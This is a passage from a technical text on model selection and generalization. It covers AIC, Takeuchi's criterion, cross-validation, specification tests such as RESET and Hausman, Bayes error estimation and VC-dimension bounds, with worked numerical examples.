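AIC = −2 log L(θ̂) + 2p

where L(θ̂) is the likelihood of the sample at the estimate. An AIC value means nothing alone, because the omitted term is unknown. The difference between the AIC values of two models estimates the difference between their divergences from the truth, times 2n. For regression with normal noise of known variance, AIC and Cp differ only by a constant, so in the worked example they rank the classes identically.

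The penalty of 2p relies on J being close to H. De Leeuw (2011), in a commentary with the same title as Akaike's paper, explains that Akaike studied models that are "not too false", meaning that their misfit is about as large as the sampling error. If a model is very wrong for the sample size, this is obvious from the likelihood, and if its error is negligible, standard theory applies. *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) requires J − H to shrink to zero as the sample grows. It also identifies a gap in the textbook proofs, which show that the neglected terms vanish in probability and then assume that their averages vanish too. The paper closes the gap with slightly stronger conditions, which also cover observations that depend weakly on one another, as in many time series.

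Even when these conditions hold, AIC does not reliably find the true number of parameters. It adds a useless parameter whenever doing so raises the doubled log-likelihood by more than 2, which happens in about 16% of large samples, however large they are. De Leeuw mentions a series for which Peter Whittle had chosen a model that predicts each value from the previous 4, whereas Akaike's reanalysis selected the previous 65. A rule designed for prediction can reasonably keep more terms than one designed to find the true order, but de Leeuw also remarks that many applied statisticians accepted AIC without much questioning.

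### Takeuchi's correction

Kei Takeuchi published the version for wrong models in 1976, in Japanese. It leaves the ratio of J to H in the formula instead of setting it to 1. With several parameters, the criterion is

TIC = −2 log L(θ̂) + 2 tr(H⁻¹J)

where tr denotes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

In the accident example, where the counts vary more than the Poisson model allows, J is four times H, so the penalty for the model's single parameter should be 8 instead of 2. Suppose an analyst with 100 months of data asks whether the accident rate differed between the first 50 months and the last 50, when in fact it did not change. Adding a second rate parameter raises the doubled log-likelihood by chance, on average four times as much as it would for Poisson counts. AIC then selects two rates in about 48% of samples. Takeuchi's penalty reduces this to 16%, the usual rate for AIC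 when the counts are Poisson.

The correction is small in the worked example, as it was for the standard error. If the inputs are random draws, the trace for the line is about 2.16 instead of 2.

To use the criterion, an analyst has to estimate H and J from the data. Shibata (1989), in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*, points out that in regression the natural estimate of the trace tends to be too high. He considers this safer than an estimate that is too low, because the excess falls mainly on models that fit badly. Still, when the matrices are large, unstable estimates of them can do more harm than the bias they remove. AIC doesn't require estimating either matrix.

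### Cross-validation and covariance penalties

Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids scoring a model on the data used to fit it. The analyst fits the model n times, each time leaving out one observation, and scores each fit on the observation left out. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed that when the score is the log-likelihood, choosing a model this way is asymptotically equivalent to using Akaike's criterion.

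With one parameter, omitting observation i moves the estimate by about ℓᵢ′/(nH), where ℓᵢ′ is the derivative of that observation's loss at θ̂. The loss on the omitted observation rises by ℓᵢ′ times this shift, or (ℓᵢ′)²/(nH). Summing over the sample gives J/H, which is Takeuchi's trace. Stone derived the general expression and then showed that it reduces to p if the model is true. Shibata concluded that cross-validation matches Takeuchi's criterion in large samples whether or not the model is correct, but matches AIC only if the model is correct. He preferred Takeuchi's criterion because it requires one fit instead of n.

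Efron compared the two approaches in small samples. In each of 100 trials, he drew 20 points from two classes and fitted a logistic regression. On average, it misclassified 25.4% of the training points and 34.2% of new cases. His formula and leave-one-out cross-validation both estimated this gap of 8.8 points with little bias, but the cross-validation estimates had more than four times the standard deviation of his formula's. He called the comparison somewhat unfair, since he had built his formula for an easier problem, in which the new cases have the same inputs as the training points.

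Efron's formula is a covariance penalty, one of a family of methods that estimate the covariances Cov(f̂ᵢ, yᵢ) and add the resulting optimism to the training error. These methods work for several loss functions, including misclassification rate, and for rules that have no parameter count. For such rules, one can simulate new labels from a fitted model, rerun the whole procedure on each simulated set, and measure how closely the predictions follow the labels. Efron found that 200 repetitions gave reasonable estimates. By 2004 statisticians had shown that cross-validation is a randomized version of a covariance penalty. The penalty gives a more stable estimate than cross-validation, but only if the model used to simulate the labels is believable.

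The covariance formula also accounts for the choice between models, which the penalties in Cp and AIC do not. Suppose the analyst in the worked example fits both the line and the quadratic to the 30 labels and keeps the one with the lower Cp. The predictor she keeps has about 2.5 parameters on average. But because the labels influence the choice as well as the fit, the covariances add up to those of a model with 3.06 parameters, slightly more than the quadratic's 3. The lower of the two Cp values averages 2.3, while the quantity it estimates averages 3.5 for the predictor she keeps. She therefore expects a squared error of 0.097 on new labels and gets 0.1005. Always using the quadratic would have given 0.099, and always using the line 0.102. With dozens of candidate models, the gap between the error she expects and the error she gets can be much larger.

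### More parameters than data

The formulas for squared loss so far assume that new cases have the same inputs as the training cases, but in machine learning their inputs are usually new. Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani (2017) prove in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* that, for least squares, new inputs increase both the error from misfit and the error from noise.

The difference between error at the old inputs and error at new ones depends on the ratio of parameters to data. If the model is correct and the inputs are normally distributed, noise in the estimates adds σ²p/n to the error at the old inputs and σ²p/(n − p − 1) at new ones. With 30 examples and 3 parameters, these are 0.10σ² and 0.12σ². With 20 parameters they are 0.67σ² and 2.2σ², and with 28 parameters 0.93σ² and 28σ². But Rosset and Tibshirani found that in ridge regression with a heavy penalty, noise adds less error at new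 inputs than at the old ones.

The classical correction cannot distinguish between models that fit every training label exactly. They all have f̂ᵢ = yᵢ, so their optimism at the training inputs is 2σ² whether they have 30 parameters or 30 million, but their errors at new inputs can differ greatly. In many experiments, the error at new inputs rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples and falls again beyond it, a pattern known as double descent.

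Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, respond by redefining the effective number of parameters for newly drawn inputs, so that it can distinguish between models that fit the training data perfectly. One can get a sense of such a measure by asking how many parameters an ordinary least-squares fit would need to have the same optimism as the model. Suppose a model fits 30 noisy labels exactly and has an error of 1.5σ² on new cases. Its training error is zero, so its optimism is also 1.5σ². Under the normal-input formula above, a least-squares fit with about 15 parameters has the same optimism, whereas the classical count for the model is 30.

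Researchers have also applied Takeuchi's criterion to neural networks. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) notes that the number of parameters predicts the gap between training and test loss poorly there, and proposes Takeuchi's trace instead. Most eigenvalues of H are close to zero in a deep network, so H has no usable inverse. The paper therefore discards the small eigenvalues and inverts H only in the remaining directions. In a larger study, *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026), the criterion tracked the gap well for networks near the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model in its parameters. Earlier tests had used two-layer networks with at most a few hundred parameters. It is less clear how well the criterion works far from that regime, where the quadratic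 approximation behind it is less justified.

Cross-validation and the bootstrap remain the standard tools for estimating the prediction error of most modern predictors. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) describes random forests and deep learning as automatic machines for producing prediction rules, and resampling as the key technology for evaluating them.

### Error against the label and error against the goal

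Each of these corrections estimates how well a predictor will match new labels from the same supervisor. If the supervisor makes random mistakes, they add to the noise variance σ², and the corrections allow for them. Systematic mistakes change the average label instead. To see what this does, let g be the value people want and f* the average label, and split the squared distance from the goal:

(f̂ − g)² = (f̂ − f*)² + 2(f̂ − f*)(f* − g) + (f* − g)²

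Cp estimates the first term, summed over the sample and divided by σ². The other two contain g, which appears nowhere in the data.

In the worked example, where people want x and the supervisor records x² on average, the terms for 30 examples are:

| Class | Distance from average label | Cross term | Distance from label to goal | Total distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 0.012 | −0.011 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
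| Quadratics | 0.009 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.042 |

The quadratic is better on the first column, as Cp indicates, but the line is better overall, as it was with unlimited data, because its cross term is negative. Takeuchi's criterion and cross-validation do not help here. Takeuchi's trace accounts for a model that cannot match the distribution of the labels, and cross-validation scores each fit on a label that the same supervisor recorded. The quadratic would also score better on a separate test set with a million such labels.

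## Tests for a wrong model and their limits, since 1969

Mallows' Cp, Akaike's criterion and cross-validation rank candidate models, and they rank one first even if all of them are wrong. A specification test instead checks a single model by calculating how unusual the data would be if the model were correct, and rejects the model if they would be very unusual. A test's false-alarm rate, which analysts usually try to hold at 5%, is how often it rejects a correct model, and its power is how often it rejects a wrong one.

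### Adding powers of the fitted values

Ramsey's RESET, published in 1969, is a test for curvature or missing variables in a linear regression. The analyst fits the regression and keeps the fitted values ŷ, then fits it again with ŷ², ŷ³ and ŷ⁴ as extra inputs. If the original regression is correct, the extra inputs should reduce the residual sum of squares (RSS) only by chance. The test statistic compares the reduction with the remaining noise:

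F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/3] / [RSS₁/(n − k − 3)]

RSS₀ and RSS₁ come from the first and second fits, and k is the number of parameters in the first. DeBenedictis and Giles (1998), in *Robust specification testing in regression*, note that the statistic follows an F distribution exactly if the inputs are fixed and the noise is normal and independent. This holds even though the extra inputs depend on the labels, because under these conditions the fitted values are independent of the residuals and can be treated as if they had been chosen in advance.

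In the worked example, the fitted values are a + bx, so adding their second, third and fourth powers amounts to adding x², x³ and x⁴. The test's chance of detecting the curve depends on the total squared misfit of the best line divided by the noise variance, which is n × (1/180)/0.09, or about n/16. RESET rejects the line about 16% of the time with 30 examples and about 51% with 100. Reaching 80% takes about 180 examples, or about 130 if an analyst who suspected a quadratic added only x².

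With more than 16 examples, the quadratic predicts new labels better than the line, so over a wide range of sample sizes RESET will often fail to reject the line even though it is the worse predictor. If x ranges only from 0 to 0.5, where the curve is closer to straight, RESET needs about 2,800 examples for 80% power.

### Comparing two estimates

Hausman's 1978 test compares two estimates of the same quantity. The first should be the most precise available if the model is correct. The second should be less precise but stay close to the right value even if the model is wrong in certain ways. If the model is correct, the two differ only by sampling error.

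If the model is correct, the variance of the difference between the two estimates is the variance of the less precise estimate minus that of the more precise one, because the more precise estimate is uncorrelated with the difference. If it were correlated, adding a multiple of the difference would make it more precise, so it could not have been the most precise estimate. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by its variance, and it exceeds 3.84 in 5% of large samples when the model is correct.

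Suppose the analyst in the worked example has 100 labels and estimates the slope twice, once from all of them and once from those with x > 0.5. If the average label followed a straight line, both estimates would converge to the same value. Since it follows x², they converge to 1 and 1.5. The estimate of this 0.5 difference has a standard error of about 0.28, so the test rejects the line a little over 40% of the time. If she had instead compared all the data with the middle half, from 0.25 to 0.75, both slopes would have converged to 1, and the test could not have detected the curve with any number of labels.

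A Hausman test can also compare Fisher's two estimates of a standard deviation. The estimates converge to the same value for a normal population but not for a uniform one. With 100 observations from a uniform population, the test rejects normality in more than 90% of samples.

Wooldridge (1987), in *Specification Testing and Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, recommends Hausman's approach for people who have no particular alternative in mind but worry that their estimates converge to the wrong values. He also points out that the standard versions of such tests assume the model gets the whole distribution right, including the noise variance, so they can have the wrong false-alarm rate even if the model is right about the average label.

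His remedy adds two more regression steps. To test whether some extra inputs belong in a linear model, the analyst fits the model without them and keeps the residuals. She then regresses each extra input on the original inputs and keeps the unexplained remainder. Finally, she multiplies these remainders by the model's residuals and regresses a column of ones on the products. The sample size times the last regression's R² (calculated without subtracting the mean) follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, whether or not the noise variance is constant.

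### Comparing two versions of a matrix

White's 1982 information matrix test checks whether H and J, the two matrices in the sandwich variance, are equal, as they should be if the model is correct. The analyst fits the model by maximum likelihood, estimates both matrices from the sample, and tests whether their entries differ by more than chance would explain.

The Poisson model of the accident counts has one parameter, so H and J are single numbers. With a sample mean ȳ and a sample variance s², the estimate of H is 1/ȳ and the estimate of J is s²/ȳ². These are equal when the variance equals the mean, so the test checks whether the counts have this property of the Poisson distribution. With 100 months, a mean of 4 and a variance of 16, the gap between variance and mean is 12. Its standard error would be 0.57 if the counts were Poisson, so the gap is about 21 standard errors and the test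 rejects the model.

The same test is very weak against the curve in the worked example. For a line with normal noise, H and J differ if the size of the residuals varies with x or if the noise is not normal. The curve changes the size of the residuals only slightly, because the misfit is small next to the noise. The following sample sizes are approximate:

| Test of the straight line | Examples needed for 80% power |
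|---|---|
| Adding x² only | 130 |
| RESET, with three powers | 180 |
| Hausman, all data against the upper half | 250 |
| Information matrix | 18,000 |

The information matrix test has also performed poorly in small samples. With ten parameters, each of the two matrices has 55 distinct entries, and the covariance matrix of the 55 differences has 1,540 distinct entries. The analyst may have to estimate them from a few hundred observations. In 1987 Taylor published a paper on the resulting bias in the false-alarm rate. Stomberg and White published a bootstrap version of the test in 2000, and Dhaene and Hoorelbeke published another in 2004.

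A newer family of tests compares summaries of the two matrices instead of all their entries. One such summary is the trace of H⁻¹J, the penalty in Takeuchi's criterion, which should equal the number of parameters if the model is correct. *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* (Golden, Henley, White and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of six versions in two settings. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, four versions had actual rates between 2.4% and 6.2%. The other two, which combine two summaries, had rates between 6.5% and 12.3%. At a nominal 1%, the worst version rejected correct models 8.3% of the time in one setting and 6.6% in the other, so the choice of version matters most at strict thresholds.

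### How RESET performs in simulations

DeBenedictis and Giles generated samples of 50 observations in which the outcome depended on three variables, and fitted a regression that left one of them out. They tested the regression with RESET, which adds powers of the fitted values, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. RESET rejected the model 10.4% of the time when the missing variable had no effect, 56% when its coefficient was 1, and only 59% when its coefficient was 2. A variant that adds sines and cosines of the fitted values instead of powers rejected the model 77% of the time when the coefficient was 1 and 99.9% when it was 2.

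The standard results assume independent noise. When the noise at each point was strongly correlated with the noise at the previous one (a coefficient of 0.9), RESET's false-alarm rate fell to 1.2%, and it detected the missing variable with coefficient 1 only 5% of the time. Newey and West's common correction for correlated noise did not solve the problem, because it raised the false-alarm rate to 24% even when the noise was independent. DeBenedictis and Giles also report that RESET can reject some wrong models less often than it rejects correct ones.

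RESET can detect a missing variable only if leaving it out makes the relation between the outcome and the remaining variables nonlinear. In the farm example, suppose that average soil quality rises linearly with fertilizer and that the scatter around the line is independent of fertilizer. Average yield then also rises linearly with fertilizer, with a slope of 3.2, although the effect of fertilizer is 2. A regression of yield on fertilizer passes RESET 95% of the time, even with a million farms.

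With several inputs, RESET can also miss curvature. Suppose the average label is x₁ + x₂², and the two inputs are independent and distributed symmetrically around zero. The best linear fit nearly ignores x₂, so powers of the fitted values are approximately powers of x₁ and carry almost no information about x₂². Castle and Hendry (2010), in *A Low-Dimension Portmanteau Test for Non-linearity*, found the same weakness in simulations, where RESET did well when the inputs had both linear and curved effects but lost much of its power when the linear effects were absent.

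The obvious repair is to add every square, cube and product of the inputs. With ten inputs this means 275 extra terms, many of them unrelated to the model's error, which lowers the test's power. In the worked example, testing 275 added terms would raise the number of examples needed to detect the curve 80% of the time from 130 to more than 1,000. Castle and Hendry proposed a compromise that converts the inputs into uncorrelated combinations and then adds three curved functions of each, or 30 terms for ten inputs. It has more power than RESET against some kinds of curvature and less against others. In one experiment, where the curvature came from the square of one input and its product with another, the compromise had low power compared with the other tests when the inputs were uncorrelated.

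Even a test for exactly the right term can have less power than theory predicts. Castle and Hendry's formula predicted a power of 0.87 for a quadratic term with 100 observations, but their simulations gave about 0.60. They attribute the gap to the high variability of x² when x is normal. Part of the gap, however, arises because the formula leaves out the fitted intercept. The intercept absorbs a third of the quadratic term's average square, and allowing for this lowers the predicted power to about 0.69.

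### Freedman's argument

Freedman generalized these observations in *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2009). He argued that a diagnostic has little power unless the analyst can narrow down the ways the model might be wrong. For example, no test can detect every form of dependence between observations, so an analyst cannot infer from the data alone that the observations are independent.

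*Mis-Specification (M-S) Testing* (Spanos, 2019) gives an example of how a wrong model can distort a test's false-alarm rate. A hypothesis about an average is tested with 100 observations at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. If every pair of observations has a correlation of 0.05, the actual rate is 25%.

This correlation is hard to detect because it can arise from adding the same random shift to all 100 observations. The shift is constant within a single sample, so the data look exactly like independent observations with a slightly different mean and variance. Unless the analyst knows the true mean or variance in advance, no test applied to that sample can detect the correlation with a probability higher than its false-alarm rate.

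Other forms of dependence are detectable if the analyst knows where to look. Spanos describes the exam scores of 70 students and a test that counts runs of rising or falling scores. If the scores are independent, about 46 runs should occur. In alphabetical order there were 50, which is consistent with independence. In seating order there were 21, more than seven standard errors too few, because neighbouring scores clustered together. The scores were the same in both orders, so only someone with the seating plan could have found the problem.

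Testing is still useful despite Freedman's argument. RESET is good at detecting departures that are smooth curves in the fitted values, and these are common. But passing a test is evidence only against the kinds of error that the test can detect at that sample size. Freedman also warns, in a passage quoted in UT Austin's *Common Mistakes in Regression Related to Model Assumptions*, that testing can become circular, with analysts redefining the model to accommodate each failure they find. Spanos rejects the charge of circularity and holds that an analyst who finds a departure should identify its source, respecify the model and test the new one as severely as the old.

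Similar limits apply to simulators, programs that generate artificial data but often give no formula for its probability. Without a likelihood, the analyst cannot calculate H and J, so she runs the fitted simulator many times and compares summaries of its output with the same summaries of the real data. If she has tuned an accident simulator to match the average count, comparing averages cannot reveal a problem, but comparing variances shows the difference between 4 and 16. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* reported a degeneracy in Gaussian models in 2026, another case in which comparing simulated and real data cannot answer the analyst's question.

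### Rejecting useful models

Tests miss important errors when samples are small and detect trivial ones when samples are very large. Suppose the supervisor in the worked example were almost fair, so that the average label was 0.95x + 0.05x². The best straight line would always be within 0.0083 of the average label, and its approximation error would be about 0.000014, compared with a noise variance of 0.09. No one would notice the difference in practice. Yet RESET would reject the line 80% of the time with about 70,000 labels and almost always with a million.

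A rejection therefore shows that the model is wrong, but not that it is wrong enough to matter. An estimate of how wrong the model is would usually be more informative, and for prediction the natural measure is the approximation error. Calculating this error exactly would require knowing the lowest population risk that any predictor could reach.

### Estimating the lowest achievable error

The population risk of the best predictor in the class is fairly easy to estimate, for example with a large test set, but the lowest achievable error, R(f*), is much harder to estimate. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that no method of estimating R(f*) for classification has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any estimation method and any sequence of numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the method's expected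 estimation error is at least as large as the corresponding term of the sequence for infinitely many sample sizes.

The lowest achievable error can be hard to estimate from a sample. Suppose each input is one of a billion equally likely codes and each label is 0 or 1. In one case, every code has a fixed label that was chosen at random in advance, so the lowest achievable error is zero. In the other, a fresh coin flip determines the label each time, so no predictor can be right more than half the time on average. A sample of 1,000 examples has only about a 0.05% chance of containing the same code twice. Without a repeated code, samples from the two cases look the same, so any estimate of the lowest achievable error must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

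Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues extended the result to squared loss in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (2003). They also showed that convergence rates can be guaranteed again if the average label cannot change too quickly with the input. Their estimator pairs each example with a near neighbour and takes half the average squared difference between the two labels. If the neighbours have almost the same average label, the difference between their labels is almost entirely noise.

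In the worked example, this estimates the noise variance of 0.09, assuming only that the curve is smooth. Subtracting it from the fitted line's error gives an estimate of the line's approximation error, 0.0056. Distinguishing this value clearly from sampling error takes a few thousand examples, whereas RESET needs 180 to detect that the curve exists. Assuming smoothness also helps less as the number of inputs grows. For d ≥ 5 inputs, the guaranteed bound on the neighbour estimator's error shrinks like n^(−2/d), so with 20 inputs, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data.

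*Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* (2013) gives a guarantee for classification under a similar smoothness assumption, with an error that shrinks roughly like n^(−1/4). Such estimators are hard to check on real data because nobody knows the true value. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021) that researchers had usually compared them only on synthetic data with known distributions.

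If a predictor outside the class has a lower population risk than the best predictor in the class, the approximation error is at least the difference between their risks. In the worked example, the quadratic gives such a lower bound for the line. But without assumptions about the distribution, failing to find a better predictor does not show that the approximation error is small.

### Statistical and substantive adequacy

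Spanos objects to the slogan that all models are wrong, because people use it to excuse skipping the tests. He says it confuses two kinds of adequacy. A model is statistically adequate if its probabilistic assumptions, such as independence and constant variance, hold for the data. It is substantively adequate if it describes the phenomenon of interest well enough to explain or predict it. He argues that an idealized theory may be substantively inadequate, but that this does not justify imposing false assumptions on the data. He wants analysts to establish statistical adequacy first, since otherwise they cannot tell whether a bad result comes from the theory or from the statistical assumptions.

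The order makes sense if the data measure the right thing. In the worked example, the labels follow x² plus noise, so the quadratic model with normal noise is statistically adequate if we assume the noise is normal. RESET rejects it no more often than its false-alarm rate, and the same holds for the information matrix test in large samples. But the model is substantively wrong about the credit that workers deserve, by 0.25 at x = 0.5.

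Suppose an analyst tests whether the wanted predictor, x, is also the average label. If she knows the noise variance and compares x with the best quadratic, 30 labels are enough to reject x about 80% of the time. The rejection is correct, because the supervisor's labels do not average to x. But x is still the wanted predictor, and abandoning it because of the test would mean adopting a model that closely reproduces the supervisor's error.

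All of these tests compare a model with the recorded labels, so more powerful versions would reject x faster and still accept the quadratic. Freedman wrote that specification error in forecasting is difficult to resolve without external calibration, and this is even more true of a wrong target. Finding the error requires information from outside the data set, such as an audit that compares the recorded credit for a sample of jobs with the work the employees had finished.

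## What a generalization bound guarantees, since 1971

A generalization bound limits the gap between the training loss and the population risk of the predictor with the lowest training loss. The limit holds with a stated probability, for example in at least 95% of samples. It applies to any distribution, even if the model is wrong, as long as the examples are independent draws from that distribution. Mallows and Akaike corrected for the average gap, but their corrections rely on a noise variance or a nearly correct model, which a generalization bound does not need.

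### One predictor or a million

Take a predictor that someone fixed before seeing the data, and let the loss be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Its training loss is the share of mistakes in the sample, and its population risk is the probability of a mistake. By the law of large numbers, the share converges to the probability as the sample grows. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the deviation at a finite sample size, for any loss between 0 and 1:

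P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is 5% at ε = 0.014, so the training loss of this one predictor is within 0.014 of its population risk in at least 95% of samples.

This argument fails for ERM, which uses the sample to choose its predictor. Suppose someone builds a class of a million predictors by choosing all their answers with coin tosses. Each has a population risk of about 0.5. On 100 examples a typical member makes 50 mistakes, but the best of the million makes about 26. ERM returns that one, with a training loss of about 0.26 and a population risk that is still about 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, each predictor has a gap above 0.136 between training loss and population risk in at most 5% of samples of this size, but in almost every sample at least one of the million will have such a gap.

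ERM therefore needs a limit on the largest gap in the class. If that gap converges to zero as the sample grows, the class has uniform convergence. Vapnik writes that uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent. ERM is consistent if the population risk of the predictor it returns converges to the lowest in the class. The claim excludes trivial cases, such as a class in which one predictor has a lower loss than all the others on every possible example.

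### The bound for a finite class

For a finite class F, it is enough to add up the failures. The probability that at least one predictor has a gap above ε is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a step called the union bound:

P(some f in F has |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2|F| exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the accepted probability of failure, and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2|F|/δ) / 2n)

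With a million predictors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.5 and ε is about 0.030. In at least 95% of samples, every predictor's training loss is within 0.030 of its population risk.

In any such sample, the predictor f̂ that ERM returns cannot be much worse than f_F, the best in the class:

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f_F) + ε ≤ R(f_F) + 2ε

The first and last steps apply the bound, once to f̂ and once to f_F. The middle step holds because f̂ has the lowest training loss in the class. The estimation error is therefore at most 2ε, or about 0.059.

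Increasing the class from one predictor to a million only roughly doubles ε, from 0.014 to 0.030, because ε depends on the logarithm of the class size. Halving ε takes four times as many examples. The bound is fairly tight for the coin-tossing predictors, since with 10,000 examples the best of them has a training loss of about 0.476, which is 0.024 below its true loss of 0.5. In most useful classes, though, many members make nearly the same predictions and fail on the same samples, so the union bound counts the same failures many times.

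In the worked example, the bound is much larger than the actual estimation error. Hoeffding's inequality needs a bounded loss, so suppose each label is x² plus or minus 0.3, with equal probability. The class consists of a million quadratics, with 100 possible values for each of the three coefficients, including those that give x and x². Predictions are cut off below 0 and above 1. The squared loss then lies between 0 and 1.3² = 1.69, so ε grows by a factor of 1.69. With 10,000 examples, the bound puts ERM's risk within 0.100 of the best quadratic's. The actual estimation error of a quadratic fitted by ordinary least squares is about 0.00003.

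Much of the difference arises because the bound allows the training losses of f̂ and f_F to err in opposite directions. The two predictors are nearly identical in a large sample, so the same noise raises or lowers both losses together and mostly cancels when ERM compares them.

### Counting patterns instead of predictors

If the coefficients can take any value, the class is infinite and the union bound gives no guarantee. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked on this problem in Moscow, had their results in draft by July 1966, and announced them in 1968. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) points out that the announcement already described a uniform law of large numbers as necessary for constructing learning algorithms. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) gave the full proofs.

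Vapnik and Chervonenkis considered a class of events and asked when the frequencies of all the events in a sample converge together to their probabilities. In learning, each event is "this predictor makes a mistake". One of their examples is the class of all open sets between 0 and 1. For any sample, the union of tiny intervals around each point is an open set that contains the whole sample, so its frequency is 1, but its probability can be as close to zero as one likes. The largest gap between frequency and probability stays near 1, however many points one draws.

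Such a class differs from others in the number of ways it can split a sample into points inside and outside an event. Vapnik and Chervonenkis called the largest possible number of splits of n points the growth function, m(n). The open sets can produce all 2ⁿ splits, while the rays "x is at most a" can produce only n + 1, because the points inside are always the lowest ones. They proved that m(n) either equals 2ⁿ for every n or is at most nᵏ + 1, where k is the smallest sample size at which the class cannot produce every split. Other mathematicians proved versions of this combinatorial theorem at about the same time.

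The growth function takes the place of the number of predictors in the bound:

P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−ε²n/8)

The proof uses an imaginary second sample of n examples. If some event's frequency in the actual sample misses its probability by more than ε, and n is at least 2/ε², then its frequency in the second sample lies within ε/2 of its probability at least half the time, and the two frequencies differ by at least ε/2. The probability of such a miss is therefore at most twice the probability that some event's frequencies in the two samples differ by at least ε/2, and this difference does not involve the event's unknown probability. The proof then pools the 2n examples and splits them at random into two halves. Events that contain the same pooled examples have the same frequencies in every split, so at most m(2n) different cases remain, even if the class is infinite. In each case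 the halves differ by ε/2 or more with probability at most 2 exp(−ε²n/8), and the union bound over the cases gives the result.

For the rays, this implies that the observed distribution of a sample converges uniformly to the true one, which Glivenko had proved in the 1930s. The 1971 bound has loose constants. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it limits the largest gap for rays to 0.107. Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the limit can be lowered to 0.014, the same as Hoeffding's limit for a single event.

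Vapnik and Chervonenkis also found a necessary and sufficient condition, but it depends on the distribution. The frequencies converge uniformly if and only if E[log₂ N]/n tends to zero, where N is the number of splits that the class produces on a random sample of n points. For the open sets, the ratio stays at 1.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rays and 2 for intervals, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. For linear rules with k inputs it is k + 1. The VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but the rules that label x by the sign of sin(θx) have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. The right θ can produce any labels on suitably chosen points, however many there are.

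A finite VC dimension d limits the growth function to about (en/d)ᵈ for samples larger than d, so d times a logarithm of the sample size replaces the logarithm of the number of predictors. The following limits come from a later inequality that Vapnik used in 1991, with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence:

| Inputs to the linear rule | VC dimension | Largest gap between training loss and population risk |
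|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 1.30 |

A bound above 1 on the gap between training error and error on new cases guarantees nothing, because the gap can never exceed 1. Vapnik concluded that when the sample is small relative to the VC dimension, even zero training error does not guarantee a small error on new cases. VC bounds are usually above 1 for large neural networks, whose VC dimension typically exceeds the number of training examples.

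### When the class does not contain the truth

In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced the model now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner must return, with high probability, a predictor with a small error, using a reasonable amount of data and computation. Valiant's model assumes that some member of a known class labels every input correctly.

If some predictor in the class has zero population risk, ERM always finds a predictor with no training mistakes. A predictor whose population risk exceeds ε has at most an e^(−εn) chance of making no mistakes on n examples. By the union bound over a million predictors, ERM's population risk is at most 0.0017 with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence. Without the assumption, the bound is 0.059 above the risk of the best predictor in the class. The 0.0017 bound applies to any predictor in the class that makes no training mistakes, so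 an analyst who finds one can use the bound without assuming anything about the labels. The assumption only guarantees that such a predictor exists.

Often there is not. David Haussler extended the model to arbitrary joint distributions of inputs and labels and to general losses, and Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, built on his work. They called learning "agnostic" when its designers make virtually no assumptions about what produces the labels. Getting close to the truth may then be impossible, or there may be no function of the input to get close to, so they needed another standard. They measured the learner against the best member of a "touchstone class" T:

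R(f̂) ≤ min over f in T of R(f) + ε

The learner may choose its predictor from a larger class than T, which can make computation easier. If it chooses from T itself, the guarantee is of the same kind as the finite-class bound above, which holds even if no predictor is correct.

The guarantee is only relative to the best predictor in the class. If the best of the million predictors errs on 40% of cases, ERM may err on 46% and still satisfy the bound. In the worked example with straight lines, the bound compares the fitted line with x − 1/6 and does not limit the approximation error of 1/180. If the average label swung between 0 and 1 a hundred times over the range of x, the best line would be nearly flat and useless for prediction, but ε would not change if the class, sample size and range of losses stayed the same.

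Kearns and colleagues also gave strong evidence that agnostic learning is computationally hard even for very simple classes, such as rules that join conditions with "and" (for example, "the first feature is present and the third is absent"). The statistical bound assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss, which may take an impractical amount of computation for these rules.

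### Why the guarantee has to be relative

No learning algorithm for classification comes close to f*, the best of all predictors, on every distribution. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) contains a computer-checked proof that every such algorithm fails on some distribution, even though some predictor makes no mistakes on that distribution.

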